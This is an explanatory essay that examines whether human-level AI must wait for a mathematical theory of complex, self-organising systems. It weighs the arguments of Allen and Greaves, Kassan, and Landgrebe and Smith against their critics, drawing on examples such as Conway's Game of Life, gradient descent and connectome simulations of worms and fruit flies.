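# Must complexity and self-organisation be mathematised before human-level AI can be built?

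## What the question asks

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI), often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that handles the range of problems people handle, at least as well as they do. Some critics argue that nobody can build one yet, with any amount of computing power, because human intelligence comes from a brain whose billions of parts organise themselves, and science has no established laws for such systems. They say engineers have no basis for a design until new mathematics supplies those laws. Others reply that engineers have often built things they could not explain, and that machine learning, which means writing programs that improve by fitting data, has worked this way for decades.

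### The objection in steps

The critics' case runs roughly as follows.

1. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the brain, which organises itself.
2. To build a system of that kind on purpose, engineers need laws from which they can derive a design.
3. Nobody has established such laws.
4. Human-level AI must therefore wait until somebody does.

This argument is a reconstruction, and individual critics emphasise different steps. Some go further than step 4. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI will never be achieved.

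Few people dispute the claim that the brain is a complex system. The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), grants it for the sake of argument and asks whether cognition (reasoning, perceiving, understanding language) must be one too. The claim that no laws exist is more open to dispute, since researchers have proposed several candidate laws and disagree about their standing. Gershenson, who is sympathetic to the field, writes in the review *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024) that it still lacks a proper conceptual framework for its central idea.

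Most of the disagreement is about step 2, which combines two separable claims. The first is that a machine as capable as a person must be the same kind of system as a brain. Rapaport denies this, arguing that AGI researchers want something functionally equivalent to the brain and don't need to recreate it. The second is that people can build such a system only by deriving its design from laws. Those who point to the history of engineering deny this.

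### Complex systems, emergence and self-organisation

The usual definition of a complex system comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) defines it as one made up of "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple ...", so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer how the whole will behave. In principle everything follows from the parts, but in practice one has to study the whole. Gershenson distinguishes "complex", the opposite of separable, from "complicated", the opposite of easy. The interactions in a complex system make it hard to take the components out and study them one at a time.

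A toy example makes this concrete. The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life, which Gardner, in *The Game of Life, Part I*, describes as a solitaire pastime on an endless checkerboard. Each cell is either live or empty and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Three rules govern it:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A live cell with four or more live neighbours dies, and so does one with a single live neighbour or none.
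- An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

All the cells change at the same moment, and each such round is a tick. Here is one tick in the life of a five-cell pattern, the glider, with O for a live cell:

```
before        after
. O .         . . .
. . O         O . O
O O O         . O O
. . .         . O .
```

The top cell and the leftmost cell of the row of three each had one live neighbour, so they died. The other three live cells had two or three live neighbours and survived. The empty cell at the left of the second row and the one under the middle of the row of three each had exactly three live neighbours, so they came alive. After three more ticks the original shape returns, one cell lower and one cell further right.

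The rules of the Game of Life specify only when cells switch on and off, not how anything moves. Yet a pattern called a glider travels one cell diagonally every four ticks, so we can predict that on an otherwise empty board it will have moved 100 cells diagonally after 400 ticks, without computing the ticks in between. This is an example of emergence, a regularity of the whole that is not visible in the individual parts. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell say the minimum sign of emergence is a coarser description that compresses the system and still predicts its behaviour. Their standard case is fluid dynamics, which uses bulk quantities such as pressure and ignores individual molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden, although many papers on language models use "emergent" for abilities that appear abruptly as the models grow.

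Self-organisation is the appearance of order from local interactions, with no central plan or controller. In the Game of Life, for example, no cell controls the rest, yet most starting patterns end as stable figures or repeating cycles, and asymmetric patterns tend to become symmetrical. People often associate self-organisation with complexity, but Shalizi, in the online notebook *Self-Organization* (1997), insists that either can occur without the other.

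Some patterns have no visible short cut like the glider's. Conway followed one five-cell figure, the R pentomino, for 460 ticks without learning its fate. Computer enthusiasts later established that it settles down after 1,103 ticks, having sent out six gliders on the way. Everyone involved knew all the rules for the parts, which are few and short in the Game of Life. So the laws that the critics say are missing are laws of the whole, which would let us predict the outcome of a starting pattern or, better still, choose an outcome and work out a starting pattern that produces it.

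Researchers have not agreed on which systems organise themselves. This is a difficulty for both the critics and their opponents, because a law of self-organising systems would need an agreed test of what it covers. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby introduced the term "self-organizing system" in 1947, and Gershenson still declines to define it, treating self-organisation as a way of describing a system rather than a property the system has. In an example Gershenson takes from Stafford Beer, ice cream left at room temperature loses order physically but approaches its best state as something to eat. Shalizi is more hopeful and proposes a measure by which a process organises itself if the amount of information needed to predict it grows over time with no shaping from outside. But the measure does not settle how to tell whether a system is organised by itself or by its surroundings, and Shalizi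 lists learning among the hard cases.

### Two other meanings of "complexity"

Computer scientists use the word in two further senses, and arguments about AI sometimes slide from one to another.

Computational complexity concerns how the running time of a procedure grows with the size of the problem. A good method sorts a list of n items in roughly n log n steps, so a thousand items need about 10,000 comparisons and a million need about 20 million. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is much harder. Ten cities allow 181,440 different tours and twenty allow about 60 million billion, and every known method that guarantees the shortest tour can become impractically slow as cities are added. Some writers infer from this that added intelligence must bring ever smaller returns. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that these results mostly concern exact answers in the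 worst case, and that people have solved instances with as many as 85,900 cities. This dispute is about how much computation problems require, so it has no bearing on whether engineers need laws of self-organisation.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that the Mandelbrot set, an intricate fractal, is simple by this measure because a short equation generates it. A long run of coin flips has nearly the highest value possible, though it contains no interacting parts. The debris of the R pentomino shows how much this sense differs from Simon's, because the shortest program for it need contain only the three rules, the five starting cells and the number 1,103.

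### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula that turns input numbers into output numbers, with text and images coded as numbers. It consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the answer on. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

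The designers choose a loss, which measures in a single number how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want, and a computer then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, and its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, averaged over many words. For a single word, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

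The usual way to adjust the parameters is gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and moves the parameter a small distance the other way. A network with one parameter, w, might multiply its input by w and be trained on a single example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. Moving w by a tenth of the slope, in the opposite direction, raises it to 2.6 and reduces the loss to 0.64. Another step gives 2.92 and a loss of about 0.03. Further steps bring w closer to the right answer, 3, without anyone solving the equation. Training a large model repeats this process with billions of parameters and huge amounts of text.

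The engineers specify the form of the network, the loss and the procedure, but they do not derive the finished behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues say that such systems show "knowledge-in" emergence, because their structure comes from a rich environment (here, the text), whereas in physics and chemistry many simple, near-identical parts produce the structure among themselves. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), treat AI systems as complex systems in Simon's sense, partly because it is hard to foresee which abilities a model will acquire. If they are right, people already build complex systems without deriving them from laws, and the critics must narrow their second step to the claim that this cannot be done for a system with human abilities.

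### Which theory is missing

When critics ask for a theory, they may have quite different things in mind.

- A theory of the brain would explain how neurons and their connections produce thought, speech and action.
- A theory of complex systems in general would consist of laws of complexity, quantitative regularities that hold across brains, markets and ecosystems alike, whatever these are made of. Simon thought one might well doubt that such diverse systems have any nontrivial properties in common, but judged the search worth making.
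- A theory of the learning method would explain why gradient descent finds parameters that work and, above all, why the trained model also succeeds on data it never met in training, which researchers call generalisation.

Mathematising any of these means giving it equations or theorems that yield testable predictions. Progress on one need not help with another. For example, someone could understand gradient descent completely and have no idea how neurons produce a sentence. The objection as reconstructed starts from a fact about the brain but then points to a gap in the general science of complex systems, so a critic has to explain why engineers would learn how to build a mind if that gap were filled.

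### What counts as human level

Definitions of the goal differ too. For Rapaport, AGI is a single system that matches human intelligence by doing, in a coordinated way, most or all of the tasks that today's specialised programs do separately. Bennett, in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), finds definitions based on breadth of human-level performance intuitive but hard to quantify, and surveys the alternatives. The AI researcher François Chollet would count a machine as AGI if it could acquire new skills at least as well as a human. Bennett's own standard is an artificial scientist, a system that can adapt as generally as a human scientist and can plan and carry out useful experiments.

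A machine could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, training on vast amounts of data might give it more skills than any person has but leave it slow to learn a new one. "Human level" also covers a range, since people differ widely, and Rapaport suggests that a machine need only fall somewhere within it.

### What "must" means

The word "must" in the critics' conclusion has at least three readings.

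On the strongest reading, human-level AI is impossible without a mathematical theory of complexity and self-organisation. Rapaport distinguishes between what is logically impossible, such as a round square, and what is impossible in practice with the mathematics now available. The second kind of impossibility lasts only until someone finds better mathematics.

A milder reading is that trial and error might eventually produce human-level AI without the theory, but only after a long delay and at great expense. This claim is hard to test unless the critic says how long the delay would be.

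One could also hold that people can build human-level AI without the theory, but need it to predict what the AI will do or to have good grounds for trusting it. As a small parallel, anyone can set up the R pentomino in the Game of Life and run it without knowing where it will end.

The same evidence can have different implications for each reading. A single human-level machine, built by people who lacked the theory, would refute the claim of impossibility. How strongly it counted against the claim of delay would depend on when it arrived. It would not resolve the worry about prediction and trust, and would make it more urgent. The absence of such a machine would not establish impossibility, because a shortage of computing power or data could also explain it.

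## The case that AI must wait for a science of the brain

Some critics accept that human-level AI is possible but argue that it is a long way off, because engineers would first have to understand the brain. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made this case in 2011 in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay in MIT Technology Review. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by about 2045, an event he calls the singularity. His forecast relied on the exponential growth of computing power.

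### Three routes and a brake

Allen and Greaves reply that faster computers would not be enough, since somebody must also write smarter programs. In a passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints, they say such software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that researchers have barely begun to acquire it. The forecasting group AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), breaks their argument into steps. On this reading the software could come from three places:

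- A detailed science of the brain. Allen and Greaves doubt that it will arrive by 2045, because science advances irregularly and major discoveries, such as the brain's capacity to rewire itself, don't come on schedule.
- A copy of a brain. Even a good scan would leave out how the parts behave, and neuroscientists know little about that.
- An equivalent built from scratch. In 2011 AI research seemed far from this, and it did not seem to be speeding up.

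Allen and Greaves add that a "complexity brake" slows the work. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of excerpts, they say that people who go deeper into a natural system typically need more and more specialised knowledge and ever more complex theories, so understanding gets harder as it advances. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons. The brake also slows attempts to copy a brain, because copying one requires knowing how its parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds: a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let anyone simulate its flight. They think the brake slows AI research too.

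The argument is strong, partly because Allen and Greaves claim so little. They suppose that the singularity might happen one day, so a future success would refute them only if it came early. The three routes also seem to cover every possibility, since anyone who has the software must have derived, copied or invented it. But the essay gives no rates of progress. AI Impacts points out that without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, nobody can tell whether a particular date will be missed, even if progress is slow and much remains to be done.

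### The worm

The computer scientist Peter Kassan had made a harsher version of the argument in *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in Skeptic magazine in 2006. Kassan says that neuroscience has no unifying theory, so "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." He even suggests that neuroscientists were losing ground. In thirty years their estimate of the number of neurons in the brain had risen from between three and ten billion to 100 billion, and in 2004 they reported that glial cells, which they had thought only held the brain together, do more than that. This is weak evidence of decline, because correcting a wrong number is a gain in knowledge. Kassan's example of a worm is better evidence.

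*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, write that the map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron signals to another by releasing a substance, and 600 gap junctions, which link neurons electrically. Twenty years after the map appeared, Kassan wrote that nobody had created a computer model of this nervous system. Cogburn argues in *The Simulation That Failed* that if knowing the structure were enough to recover the function, this animal should be easy to simulate.

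Researchers have since built partial models. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, simulates the worm from its ion channels up to its moving body and reproduces basic crawling. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. The project lacks measurements for most of the worm's ion channels, so it infers them from other species. A newer model, BAAIWorm, includes the return path, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive target, but it represents only 136 of the 302 neurons (*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, 2026). Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead but do not link it to behaviour.

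One obstacle is that, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts the worm's movements from recorded activity, but simplifies the neural side because each experiment captures only some of the neurons. The other obstacle is that the wiring diagram doesn't show every way neurons signal to each other. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the response across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram would suggest, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Kassan's sentence therefore needs amending, but 40 years after the wiring diagram, there is still no working model of the whole nervous system.

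A circuit of thirty-odd neurons in the crustacean gut presents a similar problem to the worm. Its connections are clearly established, yet the group that studies it cannot fully explain how even small portions of it work, according to a history of neuroscience quoted in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly is a harder test and has produced the more impressive models. Researchers now have two connectomes that cover an adult fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord), one from a female and one from a male. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that one such map appeared in Nature in June 2026. An earlier model by Shiu and colleagues covers 127,400 neurons of the brain and more than 50 million synaptic connections.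 Its very simple neurons add up their inputs, gradually leak the total away and fire when the total reaches a threshold. Although the model was not fitted to behaviour, it predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

Claims about flies have also gone beyond the evidence. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a simulated body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a pointed response from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington. The group connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained a network to translate between them, and the hybrid walked. Walking is therefore poor evidence that a model reproduces how a fly's brain works. Shiu, now Eon's head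 of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

A better test leaves out the training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from the female fly with settings taken unchanged from Shiu's model. They checked 15 neural pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and seven met all the criteria set in advance. In a simulated body, the model reached 95% of 32 odour sources, while a version with shuffled wiring reached 18%. The behaviour seemed to come directly from the wiring map.

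A month later Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and traced the navigation to a rule that Minnick and colleagues had written by hand. The rule slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger, and the simulated brain contributes a single number that scales the effect. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 of the 32 sources, fewer than the original. With the rule switched off it reached 1.9, the same as a random walk. With the rule on and the brain's number fixed, it reached 23.5 sources with the real wiring and 22.9 with the wiring shuffled, which suggests that the wiring contributed little to the navigation. The two set-ups may differ in some detail, since the rebuild did not match the original score.

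Muñoz Arias also ran both connectomes, at about 160,000 neurons each, with various simulated motors and muscles. The wiring alone extended the mouthparts when sugar touched them, and it made leg joints resist a push in 39 of 40 mechanical set-ups. It never held the body upright or coordinated six walking legs. In free flight, the fly tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second unless an added controller kept it level. Muñoz Arias suggests that the number of synapses between two neurons is a poor guide to the strength of their connection, and that the model omits most gap junctions and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond.

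This is close to what Allen and Greaves said about bird anatomy. Their complexity brake fits brain mapping less well, because mapping has accelerated. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Explanation has lagged behind, and inferring function from structure remains unsolved. Even the mapping has hardly begun for the human brain. The largest piece mapped at the level of synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. So in 2026 nobody can yet build human-level AI by either of the routes that depend on the brain.

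### Kassan's arithmetic

Kassan has a further argument, about the size of the job. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 30 billion neurons and a thousand trillion synapses. Suppose a program that simulates it needs just one line of code for each synapse. Microsoft Windows had about 40 million lines, so the brain program would be

10¹⁵ ÷ (4 × 10⁷) = 25 million

times as long. Large software projects fail more often than small ones, and Kassan puts the chance of finishing this one at "effectively zero". At the lowest error rate that Kassan cites, 2.5 errors for every 125 lines or so, the program would also contain 20 trillion errors.

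The arithmetic is right, but it treats data as if people had to write it. Kassan concedes that the program might be fairly simple, with the complexity in the data about each neuron and synapse, but says that "the distinction between the program and the data is unimportant." The distinction is essential to this argument. Software projects fail because people have to write the lines, keep them consistent and find their mistakes, and nobody has to do that for numbers that a computer measures or learns.

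A program with one line for each of the 124 million synapses in the male fly connectome would be three times the size of Windows. Muñoz Arias's fly model, however, uses the same two short equations for every neuron. The program takes the synapse counts from a table and multiplies them by a fixed weight and a plus or minus sign.

When parameters are learned, a system's size depends even less on human labour. By Kassan's rule, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would be equivalent to more than 4,000 copies of Windows and contain 3.5 billion errors. But gradient descent set all of these parameters, and the code that defines such a network can be a few hundred lines long. In 2006 Kassan thought a typical artificial network had no more than 64 inputs and usually about a hundred connections, so it was easy to overlook how far training could scale.

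If each synapse needs at least ten thousand numbers, as Kassan estimates, anyone copying a brain would have to measure them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of one human brain, at a resolution of ten nanometres, would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Collecting and storing that much data is a severe problem, but only for engineers who are trying to copy a brain.

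Kassan's objection about testing is also partly right. An 8-by-8 grid of black or white squares has more than 18 quintillion possible patterns, so nobody can test a network on all of them. Nobody can test an ordinary program that adds two large numbers on every input either. But the programmer can read that program and reason about it, whereas a trained network's behaviour comes from a web of connections that Kassan calls untraceable.

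### Building from scratch

Kassan dismisses the idea that human-level intelligence will emerge from any system of sufficient size or complexity as "nothing but hopeful speculation". By Kassan's figures, joining three million cockroach brains would give as many neurons as a human cerebrum, but no more intelligence than a colony of cockroaches. This is sound as a claim about size alone, since elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons, well over twice the human number. But it does not apply to machine learning, where a large network is useless until training has adjusted it to a task.

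The essay ends by comparing AI with aviation. Fifty years after the Wright brothers flew in 1903, airlines were carrying passengers and jets had broken the sound barrier. Kassan writes that AI had "nothing but promises and failures" fifty years after its founding conference in 1956. But the comparison starts from the first success in aviation and the first organised attempt in AI, and organised attempts at flight began long before 1903.

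Kassan had a stronger argument about knowledge that people write by hand. From 1984 the Cyc project tried to type common sense into a computer. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, promised human-level breadth by 2001, but the project fell far short. Kassan shows why the task is so hard with two sentences in which a committee denies a group a parade permit, either because "they" advocated violence or because "they" feared it. To tell who "they" are, a reader has to know about committees and protests, and Kassan concluded that a program would need a knowledge base on such subjects. Language models now handle sentences like these with knowledge they learned from text during training, without engineers having to write it down or neuroscientists having to explain it.

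Allen and Greaves's argument fails at the same point. They defined the complexity brake for people trying to understand natural systems, but applied it to people building artificial ones. Engineers can improve a network by measuring its errors, without a theory of how it works or how a brain would do the same job. Kurzweil objected at the time that much of AI had already progressed without significant insight into the brain. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes the field as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

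Artificial neurons began as a loose imitation of real ones, so AI has drawn on brain science, but far short of the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought engineers would need. Their defenders can still argue that training will stop short of human level and that only brain science can supply the rest. They would then have to identify an ability that training cannot produce and explain what about the brain makes training insufficient, rather than point to the general difficulty of understanding brains.

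## The case that no mathematics can capture a system like the brain

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that training cannot bring AI to human level. In their view, the brain belongs to a class of systems whose behaviour no mathematics can predict. Because a computer can only carry out mathematics, they conclude that it cannot reproduce what such a system does.

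### The argument

The foreword of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* sets out the argument in numbered steps. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer one is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system at work.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
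4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" in the mathematical sense. They model their claim on the halting problem, where mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. In their view, more memory, faster chips or a new kind of software would therefore make no difference. They think no machine could match even the general abilities of a crow, and had already said the same of insects in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021).

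In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that removing this barrier with new mathematics would take a revolution greater than Newton and Leibniz's invention of the calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." This is a weaker claim than the comparison with the halting problem suggests, because no revolution will produce a program that solves the halting problem. The 2021 paper even allows that suitable methods may be developed if mathematics and physics are fundamentally transformed. The book rules out such a transformation mainly by citing physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who thought it would never happen. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith give no proof of impossibility. They show that known methods fail and infer that all methods must.

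### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a logic system if people can predict its behaviour with logic and known mathematics. They give the example of a steam engine, whose driver can regulate the locomotive's speed through the boiler pressure. The solar system is another, as long as one considers only gravity. Each has a fixed phase space, the set of all states its variables allow. A pendulum's phase space consists of every combination of angle and speed.

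A complex system has one or more of seven properties, and Landgrebe and Smith say human intelligence has them all.

- It evolves, so its parts and even its variables change. A child who learns to swim can move in ways that no earlier description of the child included.
- Its parts interact according to their kind. Mass, position and velocity are enough to work out how planets attract one another, but each type of protein in a cell has its own partners and effects.
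- Several basic forces act together. Gravity holds the Sun together, nuclear forces power it and electromagnetism carries its light.
- It is non-ergodic, which means that long observation doesn't yield reliable averages. Someone who watches children in a playground all morning will see patterns, but the children can abandon them at any moment for any number of reasons.
- It is driven by a supply of energy and so does not settle down. Soup on a lit stove keeps churning.
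- Its behaviour depends on its context. A housefly that flies well in the open becomes erratic behind a window pane.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) illustrates chaos. After twelve rounds, a starting value of 0.3 gives about 0.55, while 0.3001 gives about 0.15.

Landgrebe and Smith say that we cannot obtain a model of a system like the brain that is both "synoptic" and "adequate". The philosopher Jonathan Simon collects their definitions of these terms in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). A synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or reproduce its behaviour. A model is adequate for a set of requirements if its errors are small enough for the result to meet them. As defined, adequacy depends on the purpose, so a model that is adequate for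 one purpose may be useless for another.

The argument risks being circular. Rapaport notes that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively. Under that definition, step 4 is true by definition, and Landgrebe and Smith have to show that the brain is such a system. If they instead define complex systems by the seven properties, the brain easily qualifies, but they have to show that those properties rule out every useful model. Jonathan Simon uses the example of spacecraft to warn against drawing that conclusion too quickly. The motion of three or more bodies under gravity has no general exact solution and can be chaotic, yet NASA has landed a probe on an asteroid, brought samples back to Earth and deliberately changed another asteroid's course.

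### Turbulence

The book's main example of a system that mathematics cannot capture is turbulence. Smoke from a candle rises in a smooth column and then breaks into swirls. Physicists know the equations for such a flow, but they cannot use them to predict where a given wisp will be a minute later. The AI-found Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026 do not change that, because they concern when these equations break down. Landgrebe and Smith call turbulence one of the simplest complex systems, and they reason that if mathematics cannot capture it, mathematics cannot capture a brain either. They add in a footnote that two 1941 papers by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov raised hopes of understanding turbulence mathematically, but that researchers later abandoned those hopes.

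That view is too pessimistic, because Kolmogorov's theory predicts fairly well how energy divides among swirls of different sizes, even though it does not follow individual swirls. Aircraft designers also combine approximate calculations with wind-tunnel tests. So people can build something that works in a turbulent flow even though turbulence rules out detailed prediction.

Rapaport asks what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence, and that electrical currents spread through the brain in a similar way. But the brain's thinking need not depend on the details of that turbulence. A computer's cooling fan also creates turbulence, and nobody needs to model it to know what the computer will calculate.

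### Whether an imperfect emulation would do

Rapaport denies that AGI researchers need to recreate the brain and adds that an imperfect emulation may be enough. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers have never been that reliable, so a sensible test would compare the number of serious accidents they have with the number self-driving cars have. A car could pass that test while still making mistakes, perhaps including some that people don't make.

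Rapaport goes further and suggests that incomplete models may be necessary for intelligence. Anyone who acts in the world has to ignore most of its detail to avoid being overwhelmed. In an example Rapaport takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a balloonist does better without information about every atom of gas in the balloon.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. They say nobody can model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, so nobody knows how to produce an emulation at any level of exactness. This answers the charge that they demand perfection, but it changes what is in dispute. Engineers who don't know how a parrot solves a problem can't copy its method, but they may still be able to build a machine that solves the problem unless the parrot's method is the only one, which Rapaport disputes.

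### Storms, simulations and coping

Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, distinguishes two senses of "emulation". The first is modelling a particular hurricane accurately enough to predict when and where it will reach land. The second is modelling a typical hurricane, which forms, turns and weakens as hurricanes do. Chaos makes the first extremely hard, but meteorologists can do the second. Uploading a particular person's mind may require the first kind of emulation, but building an AGI requires only the second. The AGI would have to reproduce human-level intelligence, which may not require human-level complexity.

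Landgrebe and Smith have a shorter argument that would rule out both. They say that whatever runs on a computer is a process of a logic system, so it can only model a logic system. Jonathan Simon replies that this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents. Conway's Game of Life runs on any computer, yet some of its patterns, such as the R pentomino, develop in ways that are hard to foresee. Landgrebe and Smith respond that such programs only produce output that looks somewhat like the output of a complex system, and that ChatGPT's output likewise only looks somewhat like the output of human intelligence.

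This reply works for some systems, since a simulated storm gets nothing wet. But a program that simulates someone doing a sum gives the right answer, and Rapaport argues that cognition is like doing a sum in this respect. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI supports this, because a machine can meet it just by producing output good enough to cope with the problems in people's surroundings about as well as people do.

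Jonathan Simon raises another objection, about the complex systems people live among, such as weather and financial markets. People get by in this world. If getting by means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of these systems, then people fail too, since storms and crashes regularly surprise them. If it means anything less, a machine with rough models might also get by. Simon adds that computer models, though flawed, are arguably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

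Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon attacks is flawed, but they say it is not theirs. This is hard to reconcile with their 2021 paper, where they reject intelligent machines because an agent would have to cope with complex surroundings that nobody can model. They also answer that humans have a universal kind of intelligence that only a complex system can have, which may be true but is the point in dispute.

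### Machines that evolve

Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?* (2024), accept that nobody can deliberately engineer a complete emulation of the brain, but suggest that people might make something that later evolves intelligence. In their thought experiment, an inorganic civilisation on a distant planet learns organic chemistry and builds microscopic machines that copy themselves. Some of these machines drift to Earth in frozen matter and evolve into human beings. If this had happened, intelligent descendants of machines would already be running the world.

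Schulz and Hastings consider the story highly improbable, but its possibility is enough to refute the word "never". They also cite a laboratory experiment in which about 800,000 human neurons in a dish learned to play the computer game Pong, as a sign that the distinction between engineering and nature is becoming less clear.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that a machine always remains a machine. Engineers design it with a model whose phase space is fixed, so it cannot acquire the new variables that evolution requires. In the 2021 paper, they add that natural selection had no plan, that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive, and that imitating evolution would be harder than imitating its products. These are serious practical obstacles. But in their argument about fixed phase spaces, they confuse the designer's model with the machine itself. A dog breeder may think only about coat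 colour and size, but the dogs can still change in other ways. If "machine" means something that cannot change in unplanned ways, then they are right that machines cannot evolve, but people might still make things that do.

### Whether engineers need a model of the brain

Step 3 rests on a general engineering principle. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people can build a device to given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how the device will behave. But this principle requires a model of the device, whereas the case against AGI depends on the lack of a model of the brain. Lacking a model of the brain would mean lacking a model of the device only if the device had to be a copy of a brain.

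An engineer could instead use a procedure that generates and improves candidate machines, and a test that measures how well each one performs. Gradient descent is such a procedure, with the loss as its test. Language models acquire grammar through gradient descent, although their makers have no complete theory of grammar.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection. They write that engineers may have built some devices by trial and error, but that if a device works, somebody has, or could build, a mathematical model that represents it closely. For a neural network this is easy, because the trained network is itself an algorithm.

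This reply saves the principle but leaves it too weak to rule anything out. If the model may come after the machine, and the program itself counts as the model, then every program satisfies the principle, including one as capable as a person. If instead the model must come first and must predict whether the machine will meet its requirements, then GPT-3 fails the principle, because nobody had a model that predicted in detail what it would be able to do. Yet Landgrebe and Smith treat GPT-3 as an ordinary engineered system.

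Some of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples also count against the stricter version. In their reply to Schulz and Hastings, they say that a machine needs a testing scheme, but that the scheme doesn't have to be mathematical. They give the example of car and aircraft tyres, and say there is no mathematical model of how these brake by friction. Landgrebe has likened the design of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its makers tried different data and network designs until something worked. He still regards it as an outstanding achievement, although a weak performer on proteins unlike any whose structure is known. Even the steam engine is a logic system only in its main function. Landgrebe and Smith say in a footnote that it is a complex system once one considers how energy dissipates in the boiler.

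Landgrebe and Smith's better argument concerns training data. A trained model learns from a sample, and the usual statistical guarantees apply only if new cases come from the same source as the sample. In a complex system, the source keeps changing. A self-driving car might meet a flock of birds flying low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball, and no collection of recordings covers every such combination. Conversations are similar, because each remark changes what can sensibly follow. Landgrebe and Smith concluded that no machine would ever hold a long, spontaneous conversation the way people do. Later language models have cast serious doubt on that forecast.

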